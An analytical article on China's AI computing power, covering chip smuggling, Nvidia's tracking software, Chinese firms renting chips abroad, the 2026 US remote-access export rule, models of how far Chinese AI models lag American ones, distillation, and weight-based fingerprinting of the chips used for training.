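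In late October a server with eight H200s sold for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times as much as a year earlier, according to one of CNA's sources. A Blackwell server cost more than 20 million yuan. The H200 server's price works out to over $110,000 per chip, four times Nvidia's own price. That is also roughly two to three times what a 950DT costs per H100e, if Epoch AI's assumed price and the reported increase are about right. Some buyers evidently find Huawei's chips too scarce or too hard to use to be a substitute.

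A buyer of smuggled servers also presumably can't count on Nvidia or their manufacturer for repairs, and a large training run stops whenever a part fails. Selling these chips isn't illegal inside China, so local firms can probably repair them openly, but how quickly they do so is unknown.

Developers cannot plan around a steady supply of either legal or smuggled Nvidia chips. Nvidia's legal sales to China stopped in 2023, in April 2025 and again in November 2026. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes an industry analyst who expects companies that had planned to use H200s for inference to move to domestic chips sooner. Smuggling has also become riskier. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries.

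### Nvidia's location tracking

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out its chips would have to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. It had already made the software a condition of official partnership in South-East Asia, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). The customer installs a program that monitors the chips and measures how long signals take to travel to Nvidia's servers and back. This locates a chip precisely enough to tell which country it is in, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, published in 2025 while Nvidia was developing the tool.

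Nvidia says the software will help customers prove the identity and location of their chips during BIS audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites in person. These checks should reveal a gap like the one at Megaspeed sooner and make large diversions through cloud companies harder to hide.

So far the system covers just over 100,000 chips, less than 2% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse. The earlier Infobae article says that by default the software doesn't require customers to share locations with Nvidia or the US government.

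The system is unlikely to affect chips already in China. Their owners have little reason to install the program, and nothing in Nvidia's announcement suggests that the program could switch a chip off. The system could still make Beijing more reluctant to accept new imports. China's cybersecurity regulator had already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in 2025, after American politicians began calling for location checks. Nvidia denies that its chips have backdoors.

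## Counting the Nvidia chips that Chinese firms rent abroad

A Chinese developer can use Nvidia chips without bringing them into China. It can, for example, rent a cluster in Malaysia, send its code and data there, and download the finished model. ChinaTalk estimates that in November 2026 Chinese firms were renting about 1.2 million H100e in clusters large enough for frontier training, roughly equal to Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025. These rented chips help explain how Chinese labs have trained strong models while Huawei could make so few chips, but like the Nvidia chips inside China, they aren't evidence about DUV lithography.

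### Why renting was legal when buying was not

American export controls apply to shipments of goods, software and technology. BIS advised in January 2009 that the controls don't cover selling computing capacity over a network, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

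The October 2023 rule made it less clear whether Chinese firms could rent advanced chips abroad. It restricted exports of these chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. But National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule did not expressly cover chips that a Chinese company only used remotely. Companies could reasonably think renting was still allowed.

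Ownership of the chips mattered. According to Greenberg Traurig (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 guidance that Chinese firms needed a licence to buy them even for a site outside China. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that BIS's January 2026 policy kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned data centres abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba still applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Either company could have rented the same chips from another owner. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in May that this was legal even if the data centre was in the United States.

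The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had already included some limits on cloud access, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. Members of Congress also proposed a Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law.

### Why rented clusters suit large training runs

A Chinese company that rents chips abroad gets a working cluster with Nvidia's network and software, and it doesn't have to handle repairs. According to ChinaTalk, smuggled chips often arrive in lots of a few hundred, and Chinese-made chips are in much smaller clusters than rented chips.

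One reported five-year lease between Oracle and Tencent covered 100,000 chips. If they were H100s or H200s, Tencent could complete a training run of Grok 4's size in 100 days. If they were GB200s, it could complete about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that time at 30% utilisation, five times what 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs could do.

In its November model, ChinaTalk counts the large clusters that Chinese firms rent abroad as usable for frontier training. In April, it had doubted that the firms could use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data between countries. That objection looks weak, because the chips constantly exchange data with one another during training but seldom need anything from China once the training data has arrived. A reader of the April article replied that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably a bigger obstacle.

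This change is consistent with the traces of Blackwell chips that Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found in six leading Chinese models from four labs. But the labs could also have used smuggled chips.

### The sites in Johor and Batam

Most of the rented chips that analysts can locate are near Singapore. Epoch AI has identified overseas sites with likely Chinese tenants, and about 94% of the computing power it finds there is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore. DayOne owns two of them, Nusajaya and Kempas, and Bridge Data Centres owns the third, MY06. Most of the remaining computing power is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam.

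According to ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI's data, the Johor and Batam sites added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. If the three Johor sites received 94% of that, they gained an average of about 220,000 H100e each, nearly three times the capacity of Huawei's whole data centre at Horinger.

Analysts mostly have to infer who the tenants are. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. That is a fairly safe guess, but a share of revenue doesn't show how many chips the customer uses or what it does with them. For smaller sites, ChinaTalk based its April estimate on tender documents and press reports, then scaled up the result to allow for undiscovered rentals.

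The total is very uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an estimate from May, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper limit assumes that Chinese firms use all the relevant cloud capacity that American labs don't rent, which is very unlikely. According to the post, the lower figure is more realistic if press reports are accurate.

Leased power capacity suggests a number somewhat higher than 1.2 million. Before the new rule, SemiAnalysis expected overseas leasing by China's largest cloud companies to double to nearly 4 GW by 2029, which implies a little under 2 GW now. That would support between 1.4 million and 2.4 million H100e if AI chips filled all of it. Some of the leased space may still be empty or hold other equipment, so 1.2 million could still be right, but the actual number could also be higher.

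### Who needs a licence now

The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers remote use as well as ownership. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, or transfers it within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a lot of computing power. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, and similar limits apply to Macau and to other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers indirect access, such as renting to a middleman who trains a model for a Chinese firm.

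The threshold is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H100s. That is very little for a frontier developer, though that many chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. According to WilmerHale, the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice the threshold as a low-volume order without a licence.

Data centres that share their work count as one data centre. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear whether an operator must add up the capacity that separate Chinese customers use. A developer might also rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites, which could be useful for experiments and inference but would be a poor way to train one large model.

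Exporters have to find out whom a data centre serves. If the operator can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation unless the exporter resolves the problem before the sale. This matters because the buyer of the chips, the operator of the data centre and the customer may all be different companies.

Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to keep serving their Chinese customers. Applying by then is not enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. BIS confirmed the deadline in guidance of 1 December and will review requests case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Under the rule, a provider that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions".

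It is uncertain how well this threat will work. Chips already installed would keep running, and the Carnegie Endowment says Chinese customers have reserved capacity in the region for five to seven years. An operator that needs more Nvidia chips has a strong reason to comply, but one with a full building and a long contract has less. BIS also treats a change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, but lawyers aren't sure how this applies to existing services.

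BIS separately requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, because it sees a high risk of diversion there. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month. Oracle could therefore receive chips in Batam without this licence, but the data-centre rule would still apply if Chinese customers used more than the threshold.

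### What the rule leaves out

The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. A system qualifies only if its owner designs and uses it exclusively for that purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content don't qualify.

This exemption could matter a lot in Johor if DayOne's main customer is ByteDance, which needs many chips to recommend videos. The same chips can recommend videos one week and train a language model the next, so BIS would have to verify how the customer uses them. Chris McGuire has warned that a broad reading of the exemption would create a huge loophole.

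The licence requirement also doesn't cover chips in US data centres, because it applies only to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this, but for now a Chinese developer could try to move its work from Malaysia to the United States. It would need an American provider willing to take it as a customer, and US officials could pressure American providers more easily than companies abroad.

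The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. BIS earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, WilmerHale notes, and now claims that power without the bill. BIS also maintains that older rules already covered a data centre if a Chinese company used more than half of the centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. A court case could delay enforcement, but it might also make cloud companies more cautious while it lasted.

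### Chips that Chinese companies design and others make

The rule also affects Chinese firms that have their chips made abroad. In January 2025, BIS introduced presumptions for foundries and packaging companies that export certain advanced logic chips (BIS, 2026). A foundry had to treat such a chip as a data-centre chip, which requires a licence, unless it could show otherwise.

BIS has now removed two ways of showing this for designers in China or with a Chinese parent, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The designer will generally need BIS's approval or authorisation. The change also affects Israeli designers, who can't qualify as authorised and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

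TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most phone chips eventually, though perhaps slowly, and is less sure about data-centre chips.

This part of the rule matters most for DUV lithography. A Chinese designer that can't use TSMC or Samsung has to turn to SMIC, where its chips would compete with Huawei's for the same production lines. The change could therefore make logic dies scarcer without reducing SMIC's output. ChinaTalk's model leaves out this effect because it is hard to measure.

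### How many months the rule could cost China

ChinaTalk expresses the rule's effect on rented chips as a delay, meaning how much later China's frontier computing power reaches a given level than it would have without the rule. If China reaches a level in June that it would otherwise have reached in March, the delay is three months. The model counts installed chips, including rented ones, in clusters of more than 2,000. It does not measure the delay in what Chinese AI models can do, which is probably shorter.

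Rented chips make up about a fifth of China's total computing power in this model but a third of what is usable for frontier training. A simple formula gives an idea of what losing them would mean. If China loses a share s of its computing power at once, and the rest grows by a factor of g each year, then:

delay in months = 12 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ ln g

Losing a third of its computing power would set China back about five months if that power grew 2.5-fold a year, or about seven months if it doubled each year. Both growth rates are illustrative.

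ChinaTalk estimates that every 10% of rented computing power that the rule stops would set China back a little more than a month by the end of 2028, so complete enforcement would set it back more than ten months. This is higher than the simple calculation, probably because Chinese firms would also lose the chips that they would have rented later.

The headline of ChinaTalk's article gives the gain as six months. At a little over a month for each 10% of rented computing power stopped, that would mean stopping about half of it. Half is plausible, but only if several things go fairly well. If the rule covers 95% of rented chips, BIS refuses licences for 70% of those, and a fifth of the refused customers find another way to get access, the rule would stop about 53%. If BIS instead approved most applications, the delay might be only two or three months.

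In ChinaTalk's view, the rule legally covers nearly all the large rented clusters that ChinaTalk can identify, so the approval rate and evasion matter more than the rule's scope. Uncertainty about how much rented computing power the rule actually stops accounts for about half of the spread in the model's results. The approval rate is especially hard to predict because BIS has published no criteria for its decisions.

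Enforcement should be easier because BIS could reach most of the visible rented capacity by watching two operators in one Malaysian state. Malaysia's trade minister also said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). But Chinese customers may already use unidentified intermediaries, and stricter rules would encourage more of them to do so.

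### The first effects

Some of the pressure came before the rule. Oracle cancelled Tencent's reported 100,000-chip lease in early November after US officials expressed concerns.

Moonshot looks the most exposed because it relies heavily on overseas providers. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, may not appear until around mid-2027, according to a source cited by The Business Times. That would be about a year after K3. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe, but this may not help much because large providers there would also need a licence to serve it. It also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

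Z.ai's case is less clear. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, and the rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the model was already late, partly because American developers had become better at blocking distillation, so we can't attribute the whole delay to the shortage of rented chips.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do, which train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic hardware. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

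Chinese factories couldn't replace the rented chips quickly. At its 2026 production rate, Huawei would need its entire output for more than 16 months to supply 1.2 million H100e, or for well over two years without foreign memory. The replacements would also be less useful for training, since many would be 950PRs with slow memory.

### Adding up China's computing power

The table compares ChinaTalk's April estimate with a rough total for the end of 2026 based on the figures for each source. All figures are in millions of H100e, with 90% ranges in brackets.

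| Source | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Rough total, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made, including chips with foreign parts | 0.90 (0.56–1.10) | 2.0–2.2 |
| Legally imported | 0.46 (0.40–0.57) | 0.5–0.6 |
| Smuggled | 0.45 (0.19–1.35) | 0.7–1.8 |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 (0.60–1.80) | 1.2 |
| Total | 2.8 (1.8–4.8) | 4.4–5.8 |

The later total adds the estimated 2026 output of Huawei and its competitors to ChinaTalk's April figure for Chinese-made chips, and the small H200 deliveries of 2026 to the figure for legal imports. The range for smuggled chips runs from Epoch AI's median for the end of 2025 to the highest interpretation of SemiAnalysis's more recent claim. The figure for rented chips comes from ChinaTalk's November model. The true total could fall outside the range because some chips may not be installed yet, others will have broken, and the rented figure is very uncertain.

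An official figure gives a rough check on the April estimate. A reader of ChinaTalk's article cited a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 billion TFLOPS at the end of 2025. If this refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to the roughly 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counted inside China, though the officials may have counted different chips.

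ChinaTalk's November figures imply a larger total than the table's. If the 1.2 million H100e of rented chips is a fifth of China's computing power, the total is about 6 million H100e, more than twice the April estimate. The rented share fell from more than a third in April to a fifth in November, mainly because ChinaTalk's count of everything else rose from about 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

New production and smuggling can explain much of that increase but probably not all of it, so ChinaTalk seems to have also raised its estimate of the older stock. Its estimate of rented chips rose by less than 200,000 H100e, although the sites in Johor and Batam alone added 700,000 between January and October. The April estimate of rented chips was therefore probably too high, unless a lot of rented capacity is in clusters too small to be included in the November count.

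The Institute for Progress puts rented chips at nearly a quarter of the total and smuggled chips at a fifth. Those shares would fit the table if smuggled chips came to about 1 million H100e and the total to about 4.9 million. ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress may therefore roughly agree on how much China rents and disagree mainly on how much it has from other sources.

Chips from Chinese factories are the largest source in the later total, but most of them contain or may contain foreign parts. The roughly 500,000 H100e that Huawei can make in 2026 without foreign memory would be about a tenth of China's computing power.

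## Translating a computing gap into a capability gap

Huawei's 2026 output has less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months. That lag looks surprisingly short if computing power matters as much as American policy assumes. One reason is that frontier computing power grows so quickly that a developer with a small fraction of it can be only a year or so behind. Another is that the Chinese developers with the closest models trained them largely on Nvidia chips.

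### How far behind the models are

An evaluator measures the lag in months by finding the earliest American model that did as well as a new Chinese model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, did this for DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April 2026 and found a lag of about eight months. According to Digital Today, CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas, and V4-Pro's results were similar to those of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

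Epoch AI's estimate is slightly shorter, at six to seven months, according to Ahmed. The Center for a New American Security gives a wider range of three to twelve months in *Red Lines* (2026). Qian notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently found Chinese models behind. Most leading Chinese models have open weights, so outsiders can test them without the developer's help.

Some comparisons report a gap in scores instead. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%, the lowest on record. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how fast scores are rising. If the best score on a test rises by 6 points a year, a 3-point gap equals six months of progress, but if it rises by only 2 points a year because the leaders already answer nearly everything correctly, the same gap equals a year and a half.

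The gap also varies between skills. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on cyberattack tasks. It scored 32.2% on the ExploitBench benchmark, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. K3 did not run code of its own choosing on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20. A developer that looks six months behind on general benchmarks could be much further behind in hacking.

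A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model and grows until its next release. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, ranked K3 third in the world shortly after its release in July 2026. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). If Moonshot were four months behind at each release and released a model every six months, it would be ten months behind just before the next one. All these measures also leave out models that American developers haven't released.

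Forecasts from late November suggest that the lag will grow. On 27 November Ahmed put the lag at up to nine months, citing the export controls, the immaturity of Chinese chips and their software, and American developers' crackdown on distillation. Hindustan Times also expects it to grow from around six months. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, has admitted that training of its Hunyuan models will slow. In June, by contrast, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the best American model, in early 2027, which would have meant a lag of at least seven months. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long".

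### A simple model of the lag

A developer can improve its models by using more computing power or better methods. If the leader's computing power grows by a factor g each year, and better methods multiply the effect of that power by a factor a each year, then after t years the leader's effective computing power is (g × a)^t times its starting level.

Now suppose that a follower has 1/R of the leader's computing power, which grows equally fast, and learns every new method immediately. Its lag L is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level:

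(g × a)^t ÷ R = (g × a)^(t − L)

Solving for L gives:

L = ln R ÷ ln(g × a)

R = 25 is close to the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of growth in the training compute of frontier models gives g = 5. If a is 3, a 25-fold gap in computing power becomes a lag of ln 25 ÷ ln 15 years, or about 14 months.

If the follower learns nothing from the leader and has to find each method for itself, it will be as late with methods as it is with models. The factor a then cancels out, and the lag is ln 25 ÷ ln 5, or 2.0 years. Methods that reach the follower after a delay of d years give a result in between:

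L = (ln R + d × ln a) ÷ ln(g × a)

With a six-month delay, for example, the lag would be about 17 months.

The value of a is the least certain number here. Analysts can estimate computing power from chips and electricity, but they can only infer the gain from a better method from how models perform. Methods also improve unevenly. For example, Epoch AI's illustration of the new post-training methods uses a tenfold saving, far more than a factor of 3. The 25-fold gap would mean a lag of about 17 months if a = 2 and exactly one year if a = 5.

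The formula is also sensitive to g, with slower growth at the frontier turning the same computing gap into a longer lag. If the leader's computing power grew only 2.5-fold a year, as world sales of AI chips have, a 25-fold gap would become a lag of 19 months.

### Which computing gap to use

The answer changes even more with the choice of R. The table keeps g at 5 and a at 3:

| What the comparison covers | R | Lag in months |
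|---|---|---|
| All AI supercomputing capacity in each country, 2025 | 5 | 7 |
| Chips produced in 2026, with no exports to China and no smuggling | 21–49 | 13–17 |
| A frontier run in mid-2026 and Kimi K3's pre-training | About 100 | 20 |

The fivefold figure comes from the Institute for Progress and implies almost the same lag that CAISI and Epoch AI measured. The institute also estimated 2026 production, and the range in that estimate depends on whether Nvidia's Blackwell chips are counted at their 4-bit or 8-bit speed. The gap in total capacity is much smaller than the gap in production, partly because China's capacity includes years of purchases from Nvidia.

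The match between seven months and the measured lag is encouraging, but no single model is trained on a country's total capacity. The last row is closer to what a developer does, and there the formula is badly wrong. Cunningham estimates that K3's pre-training used roughly a hundredth of the trend figure for a frontier run. The formula's 20-month lag would have put K3 on a par with the best American models of late 2024, but only two models in the world ranked above it.

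Some of that discrepancy may come from bad inputs. Cunningham's figure is partly a guess and leaves out post-training, and the frontier figure is an extrapolation. Comparing K3 with Grok 4, a known model, avoids the extrapolation but not the other two problems. K3 came out a year after Grok 4 and ranked above every model from Grok 4's time, with about a twentieth of Grok 4's training compute. If methods had become only three times as efficient in that year, Moonshot would have needed about a third of Grok 4's compute.

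Grok 4 may have used computing power inefficiently, but Moonshot must also have had better methods than the formula assumes or benefited from other developers' work.

### If the follower's computing power grows more slowly

The formula gives a constant lag only if both sides grow equally fast. If the follower's computing power grows by a smaller factor f each year, R grows by g ÷ f, and the lag gets longer each year by:

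ln(g ÷ f) ÷ ln(g × a)

Suppose China starts with a fifth of America's computing power and increases it 2.5-fold a year while America's grows fivefold. The ratio of American to Chinese computing power, R, then doubles each year, and the lag rises from 7 months to 10 after one year and 13 after two. Each year, China's developers would have far more computing power and better models, but they would fall about three months further behind their American rivals.

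A sudden loss has a similar effect. If China lost all its rented chips, which ChinaTalk estimates provide a third of China's computing power for frontier training, R would rise by half, for instance from 5 to 7.5, and the lag would grow from 7 months to about 9. This is close to Ahmed's forecast, though that could easily be a coincidence. The increase of about two months is much smaller than the delay of ten or more months in computing power that ChinaTalk expects if the new American rule is fully enforced. One reason is that ChinaTalk measures the delay against China's own growth in computing power, while the formula also counts improvements in methods.

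### Learning from the leader

The formula already includes one advantage of following, which is access to the leader's methods. At R = 25, the difference between immediate sharing and no sharing is almost ten months. Real sharing is between these extremes, because American developers keep many details of their training secret. But people can still learn something about a secret method once they can use the product. When OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024, other developers learned that rewarding long chains of reasoning worked. DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, four months later.

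Knowing what works also lets a follower skip some experiments. If a follower could use 20% of its R&D computing for final training runs, compared with about 10% at OpenAI in 2024, it would need half as much R&D computing for a run of the same size. In the formula, this halves R and shortens the lag by about three months. But Z.ai's split looks closer to OpenAI's, so three months may overstate the reduction for a typical Chinese developer.

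The savings are easy to exaggerate. At $2 an hour, the chip time that DeepSeek reported for training V3 comes to about $5.6 million, which leaves out the experiments, the earlier models and the cost of serving users. Commentators took the figure as proof that a developer doesn't need huge numbers of advanced chips. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Congress in 2025 that this conclusion was wrong, although he saw some merit in the related claim that export controls had failed to restrain China's AI sector.

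### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This gives the developer worked examples of good reasoning or code without finding them by trial and error. The American company running the stronger model does the slow work of generating the answers on its own chips, and the developer pays by the token. This is particularly useful to a developer short of chips with fast memory.

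American officials and companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all complained about distillation by Chinese startups before DeepSeek released V4, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted distillation activities".

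It is harder to say how much the distillation helped. The companies that complain about it also compete with the Chinese developers and want tighter controls on them, and a record of suspicious queries doesn't show what the student model learned. The best evidence that it matters is a Business Times report that the crackdown helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, presumably because Z.ai couldn't easily replace the answers it lost.

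But distillation doesn't replace pre-training. A developer still needs a base model capable of learning from the examples, and Chinese developers have used a lot of computing power to train theirs. Moonshot would have had little reason to use thousands of advanced chips for K3 if copying answers had been enough. Chinese developers have also found efficient model designs of their own, which they could not have learned from another model's answers.

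By the formula, distillation shortens the lag by about three months if it halves the computing power a Chinese developer needs, and by about ten months if it cuts it by nine-tenths. Nobody has published evidence good enough to choose between these estimates, so the effect of the crackdown is about as uncertain as the effect of the new rule on rented chips.

Distillation is also limited because a model trained mostly on a stronger model's answers will struggle to surpass it. As ChinaTalk points out, a developer also needs chips to serve a distilled model to many users, however little computing power it used for training.

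### The chips behind the closest models

DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models, often cited as evidence that China can manage without advanced foreign chips, support that conclusion only if they were trained without such chips. Epoch AI found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware, iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, came out in January 2024.

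Developers have become more secretive since then, but on 12 November 2026 Will DePue, who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published a way to identify the hardware from a model's open weights. He found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models that Chinese developers had released since April:

| Developer | Model | Chips that match |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash | B200 or B300 |
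| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1-Pro | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | M3 | B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | GB200 or GB300 |

The method depends on how software sets a model's weights before training. It fills them with random-looking numbers, which a fixed procedure generates from a single number, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. A chip splits this job among its processing units, and the number of units determines where each value ends up. *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (Kasanmascheff) gives a simplified example in which one unit fills positions 1, 49 and 97 when 48 units share the job, but positions 1, 41 and 81 when 40 do.

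Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 of these units, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. Training changes most of a model's weights, but some keep their starting values, such as those for symbols that never appear in the training data, and others still faintly resemble theirs. DePue searched for the combination of seed and number of units that would reproduce these surviving values.

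### How strong DePue's evidence is

DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations, so some would match fairly well by luck. In a search of N combinations, the best accidental match should be around √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, or about 7.7 for 6 trillion. DePue's own statistical model gives a similar figure, near 8. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because his strongest results for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations, and he checked the settings on weights he had kept out of the search.

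DePue also ran the software on real chips. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights in V4-Flash bit for bit. An H100 reproduced the surviving values in DeepSeek's older V3, and neither chip could reproduce the other model's values. A rented GB200 matched all 13 surviving rows he tested from K3. He also applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

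The only alternative DePue found was AMD's MI300X. It has 304 units, but he could produce the same patterns by leaving only 148 or 152 of them active. He could rule this out for V4-Flash, because Nvidia's and AMD's chips round some calculations differently. Of 377 surviving values on which the two would disagree, 363 matched Nvidia's result and none matched AMD's. He couldn't run this test on the other five models, but a developer would have little reason to leave exactly 148 or 152 units active on every chip.

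Outsiders have only partly checked the work. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently confirmed his results, but he hasn't named them. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, the public code lacked data for V4-Pro and K3.1-Pro in mid-November, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The six models aren't all independent cases, because Moonshot built K3.1-Pro from K3.

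The main weakness is that a developer could create a model's starting values on a few Blackwell chips and then train it on something else. DePue and his colleagues wrote that the fingerprint "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training", according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. That inference is reasonable, because developers normally create the starting values and train the model on the same cluster, and the 24 models with known hardware are consistent with it.

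Other reports also indicate that Chinese labs have had access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said in July that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and used others in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had about 2,000 Blackwell chips.

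The developers may have used the chips legally in an offshore data centre, as Fernholz notes in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, but TSMC made the chips regardless of where they were used.

The latest models DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun have traces of Nvidia's Hopper generation, so the absence of Blackwell traces doesn't point to Chinese chips. He found no usable fingerprint in DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, so its hardware remains unknown.

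### Could Huawei's chips have done the same work?

DePue's findings don't show that DUV-made chips can't be used to train these models. He estimates that V4-Flash needed 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwell chips for six to eight weeks, with a wider range of 250 to 4,500 chips. If each Blackwell chip did eight to ten times as much training as an Ascend 950DT, as Cunningham estimates for the GB300, DeepSeek would have needed 8,000 to 15,000 950DTs to train the model in the same time, fewer than the 160,000 it wants to install.

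K3 and V4-Pro took more computing to train. DePue estimates that each used thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months, and that some of the clusters cost $200 million to $300 million. At his price of about $70,000 per chip, that would buy roughly 2,900 to 4,300 chips, equivalent to 23,000 to 43,000 950DTs for training. The estimate that about 27,000 950DTs could repeat K3's pre-training in 90 days falls within this range, but DePue and Cunningham both had to work from the model's size and a guess about its data, so their estimates could share an error.

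The late arrival of the Ascend 950 and the state of Huawei's software therefore probably held back DeepSeek and Moonshot more than the total amount of computing power did.

### The lag on Chinese-made chips alone

Epoch AI and CAISI measured lags of six to eight months for developers with access to Nvidia's chips. No comparable measurement exists for Chinese-made chips alone, but the formula gives a rough estimate. Without foreign memory, Huawei can make about 500,000 H100e in 2026, 1/46 of Nvidia's output. At R = 46, the lag is about 17 months if frontier computing power grows fivefold a year and 23 months if it grows 2.5-fold. If Huawei's chips also lose 40–50% of their relative performance in large clusters, as Cunningham's estimate implies, the lag grows by another two to four months.

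These figures compare a single year's production and assume that both countries divide their chips among developers in the same way. K3 did much better than the formula predicted from its training compute. A developer using only Ascends could benefit from the same published methods, and perhaps from distillation, and so could be closer to a year behind. But it would also need chips for experiments, and would have to share Huawei's supply with everyone else who had lost access to Nvidia's chips.

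DeepSeek's V5 could provide the first useful measurement, if the company pre-trains it on Ascends as reported. CAISI could test it the same way it tested V4-Pro and compare the two models' lags. How to interpret that comparison would still depend on who made the chips' memory and whether DeepSeek had first run its experiments on Nvidia hardware.

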